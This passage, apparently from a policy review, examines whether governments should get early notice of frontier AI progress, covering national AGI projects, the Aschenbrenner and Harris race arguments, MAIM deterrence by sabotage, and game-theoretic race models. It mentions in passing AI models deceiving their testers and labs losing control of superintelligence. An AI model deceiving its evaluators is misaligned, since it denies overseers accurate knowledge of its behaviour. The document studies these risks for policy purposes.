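However, a government can believe it is in a race without acting on that belief. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, even allowing some sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China, which a country racing in earnest would not do. They also see no sign in China's public conduct that it is bent on reaching superintelligence first. If neither government is fully committed to racing yet, firm evidence that a lab had automated its research could lead one of them to commit, and the other would probably follow. Officials would have a deadline if they learned that a particular lab had crossed a threshold last month, which they don't get from general talk of a race.

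### Merging the labs into one project

A government determined to beat China might combine its leading labs into a single project, even without buying them. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that a state which monopolized the necessary computing power could in effect ban frontier training anywhere else. Early visibility would make such a merger easier to plan, because officials would know which lab was ahead and what each could contribute.

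The most careful study of this option is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). A single project would end competition between Western labs, but Forethought thinks the benefit might be small. Regulation could also restrain competing labs, and competition encourages companies that want to look responsible to publish safety research and examine one another's systems.

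The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling all Western chips could give the United States a longer lead. A country with a long lead has time to pause when its AI becomes dangerous, so a faster start might reduce racing later. But China might merge its own labs in response, try harder to steal the model, or blockade Taiwan, where companies make many of the world's advanced chips. A larger bureaucracy could slow the American project. And if politicians had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they would find it hard to pause when the AI became dangerous, even if they had time. Forethought's best guess is that racing between the two countries would intensify, but it stresses that nobody should be confident either way.

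Other countries would have reason for alarm too. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) warns that they might expect a state with a national project to use advanced AI to undermine their security, sovereignty and prosperity. It argues for a US-led partnership of allies instead, in which several governments would share decisions about AI.

Forethought rejects the idea that a merger of the labs is inevitable, and one of its reasons favors early visibility. It thinks governments could prevent an outcome people often expect, in which the leading lab pulls so far ahead through automated research that it ends up with all the power even without a merger. They could do this partly through outside oversight of how the lab trains and uses its models. If officials could see a lab pulling ahead and limit its lead, they would have less reason to merge it with the others.

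### Whether it would happen anyway

Defenders of early notice respond to all these arguments by saying that securitization will come whether or not labs report early. Powerful AI has obvious military uses, they argue, and sooner or later it will cause an accident that no government can ignore. In their view, early visibility can only change when securitization comes and how well officials handle it.

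Leicht accepts a good part of this. He calls his position "optimistic fatalism" and says securitization will happen because states are powerful and the risks are real. He thinks it can be good for governments to take those risks seriously. But he also thinks the timing and quality of securitization matter. Since restrictions tend to stay in place, he wants to slow the process down while people look for better solutions, and he objects to a system in which the intelligence agencies see everything first.

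Research on securitization gives some reason to doubt that it is inevitable. According to *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a technology becomes a security issue when influential people persuade others that it threatens their survival, and the result varies by country because institutions differ. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) adds that the public and legislators have to accept the claim. People who use AI at work every day have their own impressions of it to weigh against abstract warnings. But when a state classifies the technology, outsiders lose that direct experience and are less likely to resist the warnings. This argument is theoretical, but it suggests that secret early visibility could help bring about the securitization that defenders of such visibility consider inevitable.

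Even if the outcome were certain, its timing would affect a race. If a government would push ahead as soon as it understood the technology, telling it a year earlier would add a year of racing, at a time when labs knew less about keeping their models under control. If it would push hardest after a shock, early notice might help it avoid the worst mistakes. Leicht observes that when Congress acts late and in a hurry, it often gives the executive more power, as it did with the PATRIOT Act after the September 11 attacks. This supports early notice only if the notice reaches Congress. If the NSA alone received a classified report, most legislators would still learn of the danger from the shock.

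## The view that the state should join the race or deter it

Writers who think the United States and China are already racing, or soon will be, give little weight to opponents' objection that early government visibility into the labs would speed up a race. Some of these writers want the American state inside the labs so that the United States wins. Others want each state to monitor the other's projects and threaten to sabotage any bid for dominance.

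### How a lead could pay for caution

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the first full case for winning the race in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead of 20 to 30 years can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, yet it lost more than 3,000 tanks in a 100-hour ground war, while the American-led coalition lost 31. Aschenbrenner expects AI scientists to do decades of weapons research in a few years, so he thinks a lead of a year or two in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

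A lead would also give the leading country time for safety work. Suppose an American lab automates its research in January and the best Chinese lab will do the same twelve months later. If the American lab finds that its models deceive their testers, it can stop for six months to fix this and resume six months ahead. If its lead were only two months, the same pause would leave it four months behind, and its government would probably tell it not to stop. Aschenbrenner describes a pause like this as a way to "cash in" part of a lead. A lab could also use its lead by moving many of its chips from building the next model to making the current one safe.

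He doesn't expect a treaty to achieve the same thing. The superpowers could cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of warheads, so a country that cheated by building more would not have gained much. Cheating on an AI treaty would gain a country far too much if a few months' head start could be decisive.

This argument depends on the gap between the two countries, which grows when the United States speeds up or when China slows down or steals less. If spies copied the American lab's model in January, the lead in the example would fall from twelve months to nothing. Aschenbrenner would therefore accept security measures that slowed American research by 10 percent. A single lab that slowed down might lose customers to rivals, but he thinks the country is better off keeping 90 percent of its progress to itself than sharing all of it with China.

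Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, go further, arguing that the United States has no lead until it secures its labs. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, of Gladstone AI, interviewed more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers and former intelligence officers. They point out that American agencies are not allowed to spy on American companies but Chinese agencies do, so Beijing may at times know more than Washington about what OpenAI has built. They want the government to delay China's progress and secure American labs before pushing ahead, because otherwise the work would help China at least as much as the United States.

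Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) is a lab's version of the argument. In one of its two scenarios, American models lead Chinese models by 12 to 24 months by 2028, and in the other by only a few months. Anthropic expects a race that close to push companies on both sides to release models without prudent safety measures and to make governments reluctant to regulate. It also thinks a long lead would make Beijing more willing to talk about safety.

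Anthropic believes such a lead is achievable because China is short of chips. It cites an analysis that estimates Huawei's output, measured in total computing power, at 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. To widen the gap, Anthropic asks the government to stop chip smuggling, keep Chinese labs from using American chips in foreign data centers, and act against distillation, in which a lab trains a model on the outputs of a rival's model. These measures would slow China rather than speed up American labs. They would also protect Anthropic's business, since Chinese labs sell cheaper models to some of the same customers.

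### Whether anyone would spend the lead on caution

A country can have a long lead even when none of its labs does. If three American labs are weeks apart and the nearest Chinese lab is a year behind, any of the three that stopped alone for six months would fall months behind the other two. The argument for a lead is therefore much stronger if officials have early visibility and the power to make all three stop together.

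They might still prefer to go faster. Many lab insiders told Harris and Harris that their labs' leaders would not act on signs that a model was deceiving people, especially under pressure to release something new. A government project would be under similar pressure. Harris and Harris describe an "imperative for speed", although the researchers they spoke to typically put the chance of losing control of a superintelligence at 10 to 80 percent. To slow such decisions down, they want any training run that might produce a weapon to require approval from several officials, including one responsible for keeping the AI under control.

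Officials would also have to know how long their lead was. Anthropic estimates the current lead at "at least several months" but acknowledges that such estimates are uncertain. A cautious intelligence agency that could not tell whether the lead was four months or twelve would plan for four, and officials would not use the lead to proceed more carefully. Better intelligence about China would help more than better reports from American labs. Harris and Harris think such intelligence might even give the United States the choice not to build superintelligence if it seemed impossible to control, presumably because officials could see that China wasn't about to build one either.

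The more serious objection is that trying to win the race would provoke China. Harris and Harris concede that the US could not hide a national project, because it would use too much electricity, and that China would speed up its own work and try to disrupt the American effort. But they doubt China could push much harder than it already does. They cite an AI investment worth about $275 billion, adjusted for Chinese prices, that China announced within days of the American Stargate project. Rendall and colleagues think China has not yet joined a race in earnest and that the United States could still provoke one.

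A longer lead could also make an attack more likely. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that adversaries may be tempted to start a preventive conflict if the United States looks set to get powerful AI well before anyone else. Aschenbrenner expects the incentives for a first strike to be "tremendous" at first. To counter them, he proposes offering China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win. America would leave China's internal affairs alone and share the peaceful benefits of AI, and China would accept limits on its own AI. But by then China would have the least time left to stop the American project by force, and it would have only America's word that the promises would be kept.

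The United States could try to make its promises more credible. *Demonstrating Restraint* considers adding respect for other countries' sovereignty to the rules that govern a model's behavior, and changing who inside the government may use the model. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney discusses a similar rule, under which an AI would refuse to help overthrow foreign governments or build a successor without the same restriction. He doubts that any earlier promise could bind a country once it was strong enough to ignore everyone else.

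### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, doubt that rivals would let any state win the race. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They reason that a state with the only superintelligence would either dominate its rivals or lose control of the system, and that either outcome would harm the rivals. The rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it was ready, and a state that expected this would have little reason to start.

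They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The attacks would begin with covert sabotage, perhaps of a training run. If that failed, they could escalate to open cyberattacks, then strikes on data centers, and finally threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI. This might produce a stalemate that postpones superintelligence, so deterrence is meant to slow the race, unlike the attempt to win it.

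The threat has to work before anyone finishes, and a formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) helps explain why. In a nuclear standoff, a first strike makes sense only if the prize is worth more than

*V\** = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*

Here *π* is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, *D* is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and *I* is the loss from making the attempt. If *I* is 10 and *D* is 100, a strike with an even chance of success is worthwhile only if the prize is worth at least 120. With one chance in ten, the prize must be worth at least 1,000. States with well-protected arsenals therefore have good reason not to strike each other. The loser of a race to AGI would have no effective means of retaliation and would share in the disaster if the winner lost control. Fear of disaster therefore does not hold either side back, because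 waiting is not safe.

MAIM requires visibility across borders because a state can't threaten a project it doesn't know about. The United States and China would have to see into each other's labs, and each government would also have to see into its own. Private companies make most of the important decisions about American AI, and one of them could, without telling Washington, cross a line that Beijing was prepared to enforce. If Harris and Harris are right that Chinese spies sometimes know more than American officials, the United States could be attacked for something its own government hadn't noticed. This is a strong reason to give Washington early notice, but secret notice would not reassure China.

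Whether states would behave this way is uncertain. Delaney divides the prediction into three steps and estimates the likelihood of each. He thinks it 70 percent likely that China would expect an American superintelligence to take away nearly all its power, 60 percent likely that China would then respond with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, and 60 percent likely that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these estimates give the prediction about a 25 percent chance of being right.

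One reason for doubt is that a state could see a project clearly and still not fear it. Delaney notes that influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. Chinese spies could report everything an American lab did, and their superiors might still see no cause for alarm. *Against racing to AGI* argues more generally that MAIM works only if the key decision-makers already believe in it.

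### Seeing a project in time, and knowing where the line lies

Satellites can count data centers, but Arnold (2025) argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that buildings and chips are a poor guide to progress because a better algorithm can do the work of more hardware. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model that needed far less infrastructure than its American competitors. The next breakthrough might be over before spies could report it. American officials might also see a threat where there is none. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, they might mistake this for a bid for superintelligence and attack.

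Spying brings its own danger because an agent who can check a lab's progress can usually steal its work too. A government that discovers the agent cannot tell whether the agent came to monitor the lab or to steal from it.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not states adopted MAIM. They want rivals to discuss their limits, escalate in small steps and eventually inspect one another's data centers, which should make a mistaken attack less likely. This is a good answer if states would turn to sabotage anyway. But by Delaney's figures, the chance that China would do so is only 42 percent (0.7 × 0.6), and if it wouldn't, a policy that encouraged threats of sabotage would add a danger.

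The line is hard to draw. Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research, in which thousands of AIs design their successors. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) objects in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that this is about as late as a state could react. Labs also automate their research gradually, so no single day's progress would seem worth a war. A rival could demand inspections to find out how far a lab had gone, but MIRI thinks this argument is circular, because the threat meant to win access to the lab depends on information that only access would provide.

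Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without an exact line. Nobody knows how destructive a cyberattack on the American power grid would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find out. They also say that most forecasts allow months or years between automated research and superintelligence, which would leave time to act. However, a lab can automate most of its research without any outward sign, whereas a power cut is obvious to everyone. MIRI would draw the line earlier, at things that are easier to see, such as making advanced chips or concentrating them in large data centers. Enforcement would then depend less on what labs reported about their models, but some of AI's benefits would be lost or delayed.

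Critics also doubt that the threat of sabotage would be strong enough to deter a state. MIRI notes that after an attack on a training run, developers could resume from the last saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr add in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025) that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja say the threat would still be useful because the state would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centers, leaving less for research.

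Mueller and Mazarr of RAND would rather reduce the fear of coming second. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare defenses against an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, whoever is ahead. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint and assurances instead of threats. Their approach makes most sense if superintelligence would not defeat a nuclear deterrent. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence. If Fearon is right, a country could survive coming second, and news of a rival's breakthrough would be less alarming.

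### What an agency would do with the news

Suppose a lab tells the NSA that its models now do most of its research. An agency that wanted to win would start by protecting the lead. Aschenbrenner would vet staff strictly, move the work to data centers with no outside connections, and have the NSA or a similar body constantly attack the lab's systems to find weak points. Harris and Harris found that some labs filter what reaches the government through executives and policy teams, so they also want officials to hear directly from researchers. The agency could combine that information with its own intelligence on China to advise the president on how long the lab could pause without losing the lead.

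Harris and Harris also say that no national project could be secure without offensive operations against rivals from the first day, and they want new AI capabilities that can "buy America time" to be used quickly in those operations. Opponents of early notice fear that agencies that see a powerful model will want to use it, and under this plan they would be expected to do so.

An agency committed to deterrence would want to know whether the lab had crossed, or was about to cross, a line that China might enforce. If it had, the president would have to restrain the lab and convince Beijing that the restraint was real. Meanwhile, the agency would look for the same signs in China and prepare ways to disrupt a Chinese project, beginning with the mildest.

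The two policies conflict most directly over how well to protect the lab. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), deterrence by sabotage requires security strong enough to keep models from terrorists and other private groups, but weak enough for rival states to see each other's progress and interfere. Delaney suggests that anyone who favors MAIM should not aim for the fifth and highest of RAND's security levels, roughly the level Aschenbrenner wants the NSA to help labs reach. Inspections could in principle let China check on an American project without letting China copy it. Until inspectors can do that reliably, any American lab that China can monitor is also vulnerable to Chinese theft.

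## What formal models say about knowing who is ahead

Governments need to know how far along each side is, whether they want to win an AI race or deter one. Economists, philosophers and political scientists have built mathematical models to study how this knowledge affects competitors' caution. In a typical model, two or more players decide how careful to be, and the modeller looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own. The resulting percentages are useful for finding out which assumptions make knowledge dangerous, but they are not forecasts, because nobody can measure most of the inputs.

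### Why ignorance can be safest

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Most later models build on it. Each team has a random capability, *c*, between zero and a maximum, *µ*. The team then chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

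A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much the team loses when a rival wins safely. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins safely, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. Differences in ability mostly decide the race when *µ* is large, but when *µ* is small, a team can easily overtake a more capable one by skipping precautions.

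Armstrong and colleagues solve the model for three levels of knowledge. With two teams, *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2, their formulas give these results:

| What the teams know | What they do | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | Both take full precautions | 0% |
| Only their own capability | Each sets its safety at half its capability | 33% |
| Everybody's capability | The leader's safety equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1 | 42% |

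Not knowing who is ahead makes the teams safer because neither can tell whether it needs to take risks to win. Suppose both take full precautions and one considers lowering its safety from 1 to 0.98. Its chance of winning would rise by one percentage point, but in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, it would now run a 2 percent risk of disaster. The gain and the loss cancel, so it has no reason to lower its safety.

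A team that knows its own capability can tell whether cutting safety is worth the risk. In the example, a team with a capability of 1.8 expects to win and chooses a safety level of 0.9, while a team with a capability of 0.4 expects to lose and chooses 0.2. The strong team still wins if the two compete, so disaster is most likely when both teams are weak.

When every team's capability is public, the danger comes from close races. The leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, again up to a maximum of 1, so it falls to zero as the lead does. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses 0.6. To draw level, the second team would have to cut its safety to 0.3. Winning would then be worth 0.3 on average, but letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × (1 − 0.5), which is also 0.3, so the second team gains nothing by cutting. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would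 gain by overtaking it.

Even in this model, more knowledge can reduce risk. If enmity is 0.5 and *µ* is 1, the chance of disaster is zero when teams know nothing, 56 percent when they know only their own capability, and 42 percent when they know everybody's. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to share what they know when enmity and *µ* are both low, and to keep it secret when either is high.

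The number of competitors also matters. With five teams instead of two, the chance of disaster in the table would be at least 60 percent, whatever the teams knew. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a related finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources toward speed.

### When a small lead guarantees nothing

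The 2013 result depends heavily on the rule that the team with the highest score always wins. Under that rule, a tiny cut in safety can turn a certain loss into a certain win, so evenly matched teams have a strong incentive to undercut each other on safety. Research doesn't usually work like this, since a team that is slightly behind may get lucky and win.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck to the model. Their players are two states. Each has a capability, *x*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, which gives it a net performance of *k* = *x* − *s*. The chance that state 1 wins is

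P(1 wins) = e^(*m*·*k*₁) / (e^(*m*·*k*₁) + e^(*m*·*k*₂))

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718 and *m* is decisiveness, or how far a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. At *m* = 0 the race is a coin toss. As *m* grows without limit, the better performer wins for certain, as in the 2013 model. State 1's expected payoff is

*s*₁·P(1 wins) + (1 − *η*)·*s*₂·P(2 wins)

where *η* is enmity.

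Under full enmity (*η* = 1), the second term disappears, and a state's payoff is its safety multiplied by its chance of winning. If two equally capable states both choose a safety level of 0.9, each has an even chance of winning and a payoff of 0.45. If one then cuts its safety to 0.7, it moves 0.2 ahead in performance.

| Situation | Payoff at safety 0.9 | Payoff after cutting to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
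| Equal capability, *m* = 1 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Equal capability, *m* = 10 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 ahead in capability, *m* = 10 | 0.89 | 0.70 |

When *m* is 1, the cut raises the state's chance of winning only from 50 to 55 percent, which doesn't make up for the extra risk of disaster. When *m* is 10, the cut raises it to 88 percent, enough to justify the risk. But with the same *m*, a state that is already 0.5 ahead would win more than 99 percent of the time without cutting, so the cut would add risk while barely improving its chance of winning.

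These are single moves, and the other side would respond. At *m* = 10, two equals would keep undercutting each other until their safety fell to 0.2. If *m* were 2 or less, both would stay at full safety. The state that is 0.5 ahead would also have to give up some safety to stay in front, because its rival, which has almost no chance of winning at a safety of 0.9, could raise its payoff from less than 0.01 to 0.2 by cutting its safety to 0.4.

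Learning a rival's capability therefore makes states compete less if the gap is wide and cut corners if it is narrow. In the main simulation by Emery-Xu and colleagues, public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only when *m* is above about 6. As *m* falls below that, luck plays a larger part and cutting corners gains less, so states that know they are level soon become more careful. States that know only their own capability adjust more slowly, because the weak ones still have reason to think they are behind.

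The figure of 6 comes from a simulation with *µ* = 1.44 and *η* = 0.9, and other values would move the switching point. For the simulated values, the 2013 formulas give a chance of disaster of about 49 percent under both private and public knowledge. One 2013 result still holds when luck is added: the race is never riskier when states don't know their own capability than when each knows its own.

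In a summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager point out that leading AI labs regularly published results about their capabilities and still invested in safety research, contrary to what the 2013 model predicts for close competitors. This is weak evidence against the model, since labs may have other reasons to do safety research, such as pleasing their staff. They add that the race could be more dangerous than the basic model implies if the loser's carelessness can also cause a disaster, for example when a lab that is behind runs an unsafe test. Competitors then take less care overall because each gets less of the benefit of its own precautions.

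### Where an agency with early notice fits in

To apply these results, suppose each player is a state whose officials don't at first know what their own labs have built. If a security agency gets early visibility into the labs, the state learns its own capability. The rival state learns it too if the agency's findings get out through a leak, espionage or a government announcement.

| What happens | Armstrong and colleagues | Emery-Xu and colleagues |
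|---|---|---|
| States learn what their own labs have | More dangerous, or no safer | More dangerous, or no safer |
| Each state also learns what its rival has | More dangerous when enmity is high and capability counts for a lot; can be safer when both are low | Safer, unless decisiveness is high |

On this reading, the models weigh against the main proposal. In them, secretly notifying an agency is the one change that never helps, while the leak that opponents fear might make the race safer. But the models match the real situation poorly in several ways.

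In the models, both sides learn their own capability at once, but an American reporting rule would inform only the American government. Armstrong and colleagues don't consider this case, but the risk can be calculated from their assumptions. If only one of the two teams in the first example learned its own capability, the chance of disaster would be about 8 percent, compared with zero when neither knew and 33 percent when both did. Informing only one side still adds risk, though much less than the table suggests.

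Complete ignorance is also an extreme assumption. Officials can buy access to the public models, and they know roughly how many chips each lab has. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe complete ignorance as a lower bound on what states know, and they expect real states to understand at least something about how to build the technology.

The most serious mismatch is that the models treat a government and its labs as a single player, which both knows its capability and chooses its level of safety. In the United States, the labs choose most of the precautions, and they already know what they have built. If the labs are the players, the race has been one of private knowledge from the beginning, and telling the NSA changes nothing until officials use the information to change the labs' choices. The models then can't show whether early notice is dangerous, because that depends on what officials do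 next.

The effect of a leak is easier to judge, but depends on how decisive the race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low while nobody knows which approach will work, and high when developers are improving something that already works or expect rapid progress. In 2023 they warned against hype about AI because experts thought human-level systems were decades away. That reassurance is out of date by late 2026, because labs are improving models that already do much of the labs' programming, and automated research could turn a lead of a few weeks into a much larger one.

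If the model is right, the risk of sharing a report depends on when it is made. A report that a lab had just automated its research would come at about the time decisiveness was highest, when a leak would do the most harm. Routine reports from an earlier stage would be safer to share, and sharing them might even calm the race. A government that wants to be open with its rivals should therefore start before it has anything alarming to report.

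### When each side can watch the other slow down

In the 2013 and 2023 models, each player chooses its level of safety only once, but real labs can watch one another and respond. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei said they would prefer to slow down if all their competitors did. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines why firms with this preference might still race.

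In one model, two firms develop a technology, and the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits grows as the leader advances. Either firm can stop, but it can't start again. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will follow.

A delay changes this. Suppose one firm stops and the other doesn't find out for a year. The firm that stopped loses ground all year, and the danger continues because its rival is still racing. If the delay is long enough, there is never a good time to stop first. Both firms may then race forever, which makes disaster certain.

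Faster news doesn't always help, however. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that each suspect their rival will never stop. If the firms distrust each other deeply, they always race to disaster. If they trust each other moderately, better monitoring can at first make things worse, because each firm has little to lose by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, and so neither wants to go first. A firm is better off stopping without waiting only when monitoring becomes faster still. A government that slightly improved monitoring might therefore get no pause, even if a much larger improvement would have produced one.

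Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, bring the argument closer to internal deployment. In their model, firms can slow down and speed up. Safety research advances at a steady rate *g*, slower than a firm's top speed of 1, and disaster becomes possible whenever the best AI gets ahead of safety. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, they can hold to the pace of safety research, and racing regardless of what the rival does is no longer an equilibrium. In between, either outcome is possible. The firms can sustain restraint if each goes slowly only as long as the other does, and both race from then on if one breaks away.

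The threat works only if a firm notices that its rival has pulled ahead. Suppose a firm sees its rival's new model only when the rival deploys it, after a lag *L*. A firm that cheats can then build a lead of *L*·(1 − *g*) before anyone reacts.

Cheating becomes more tempting the longer a rival takes to notice it. In an example with numbers close to those in one of the paper's illustrations, keeping pace is worth 0.40 to each firm. Cheating is worth 0.34 if the rival notices at once, so neither cheats, but 0.41 if the rival takes one unit of time to notice, so restraint breaks down. The break-even lag is about 0.6 units. The units are arbitrary, but the lag corresponds to real delays, such as the six months OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 before the public did.

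Fudenberg and Koh see this as a reason for firms to commit to revealing their internal progress. They suggest using outside evaluators who work inside the labs, such as staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. This is the strongest formal argument for early visibility, but it requires competitors to learn what is happening. Google would learn nothing about OpenAI's progress from a secret report to the NSA. The report would help only if the agency or some other body could assure every lab that the others were keeping to the agreed pace, and if the labs believed it. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, where an American agency's assurance would be much less credible.

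### Rushing to deploy, or choosing to pause

The preemption model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first published in December 2025, is more pessimistic. It was the source of the earlier comparison between an AI race and a nuclear standoff, and its equations show why fear of a shared disaster might restrain nobody. Two states are close to having AGI, and each must decide whether to deploy it first. Their payoffs are

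Leader: (1 − *S*)·*π*·*V* − (1 − *π*)·*D* − *I*

Follower: *S*·*π*·*V* − (1 − *π*)·*D*

*V* is the value of the prize, *S* the follower's share of it, *π* the chance that the AI is safe, *D* the cost of disaster and *I* the cost of deployment. The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it does not affect the choice between leading and following. A state prefers to lead whenever *V* is greater than *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)·*π*).

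Suppose the winner takes everything (*S* = 0), deployment costs 10 and the AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe. Each state will rush to deploy if the prize is worth more than 12.5, however bad the disaster would be. With a disaster that causes a loss of 100, a state with no rival would deploy only for a prize worth at least 37.5. For any prize between those values, both states rush to deploy even though they expect a net loss. The paper calls this range the "suicide region", and it grows as the disaster gets worse.

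Information about who is ahead can make a race safer early on and more dangerous near the end. If inspections show early that the rival is years away, the leader can weigh the danger of its system without worrying about being overtaken. If they show late in the race that the leader is about to deploy, the state that is behind may launch an unsafe system before it loses everything. The paper argues this in words and does not derive it from the equations, but it agrees with Emery-Xu and colleagues that news about a rival is most dangerous late in a race. It suggests guaranteeing the loser a share of the benefits, because an even split would leave neither state any reason to go first.

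The disaster term cancels only because the model assumes that if one state waits, the other deploys anyway, with the same risk. If one state's waiting led the other to wait too, it would reduce the danger, and a worse potential disaster would give each state more reason to wait. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where firms can respond to each other in this way, a higher risk of disaster makes restraint easier to sustain.

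*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) uses a model to show that states might pause out of self-interest. Two states each choose between pausing, which is safe, and racing, which carries a 15 percent risk of losing control if the racer wins. Unlike Armstrong and colleagues' model, this one allows the harm from a disaster to be greater than the benefit of a safe victory. It also includes uncertainty, written *σ*, about whether anyone can build superintelligence and what it would take.

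Their formulas give the cost of disaster, *C*, at which a pause becomes the better choice. A *C* of 1 means that a disaster would be as bad as a safe victory would be good. For two equal states in a race where the winner takes everything, the thresholds are:

| A state prefers to pause | Low uncertainty (*σ* = 0.1) | Higher uncertainty (*σ* = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| if its rival pauses too | *C* above 1.59 | *C* above 0.76 |
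| even if its rival races | *C* above 8.86 | *C* above 2.16 |

Uncertainty makes a pause easier because a state that isn't sure a sprint would succeed has less to gain from one. In this model, a report that a lab had automated its research would remove some of that uncertainty and encourage both states to race if both learned of it. News that the lab's AI models were deceptive would discourage racing, as in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, here by raising officials' estimate of *C*. Roussel and colleagues think the perceived cost has been rising since 2023, citing open letters, opinion polls and the creation of government institutes for AI safety.

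A gap between the states can also undo a pause. Suppose *σ* is 0.1 and *C* is 2. Two equal states would each pause if the other did. If one is ahead by 0.2, the leader is still willing to pause, but the state behind would pause only if *C* were above 3.56. Since *C* is only 2, it races to overtake the leader while the leader pauses. This differs from the finding of Emery-Xu and colleagues that a wide gap calms competitors, partly because a state in this model must either pause or race, and can't take a little more care as its position improves.

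Roussel and colleagues don't model what happens when states are unsure who is ahead. They conjecture that this uncertainty would make a pause easier, but they base the conjecture on the 2013 paper, so it adds no independent support.

### Mistakes, bargains and orders

In the models that compare levels of information, players have no false beliefs. Even a state that can't see its rival's capability knows the correct odds of what it might be. Real officials can be badly wrong about a rival, as the Americans were when they feared a German atomic bomb, and such an error can start a race that accurate information would have prevented.

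Mistakenly believing that one is behind may be especially dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of races between states, finds that a highly hostile state close behind the leader will cut corners to gamble for the lead, so the shared risk falls if it catches up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers similar evidence, though its main findings came from exploratory analysis and its participants risked only their own losses, not a disaster for everyone. Reports from American labs could correct a false belief about American capability, but they could not show that China was further behind than officials thought.

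States can also misjudge safety. In the preemption model, a state that thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's has an extra reason to go first. With the earlier numbers, suppose it believes that its own system has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 percent. Multiplying that 10-point difference by the disaster cost of 100 gives a benefit of 10, which covers the whole cost of deployment. The state would then go first even if winning were worth nothing, because it sincerely believed it was protecting everyone. An agency with access to its own country's labs might discover that their safety work was weaker than their leaders claimed, which it could not learn from a report the labs wrote themselves.

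The 2013 and 2023 models don't include bargaining. Players can't promise to slow down, pay a competitor to stay out or trade safety methods for inspections. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that secrecy can reduce trust and so make agreements harder to reach. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that governments could use information about capabilities to identify states that are far behind and offer them technology or money not to race. Where the models find that ignorance is safest, they don't account for these uses of information.

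The 2013 model also leaves out a government's power to give orders. If every team in the model answered to one government, that government could remove the risk by requiring full precautions from all of them, whatever they knew about each other. If a foreign rival were in the race, the order would reach only the domestic teams. Roussel and colleagues add that a government is not really a single player, because a party that must win an election every four years may prefer short-term gains to the country's long-term interest.

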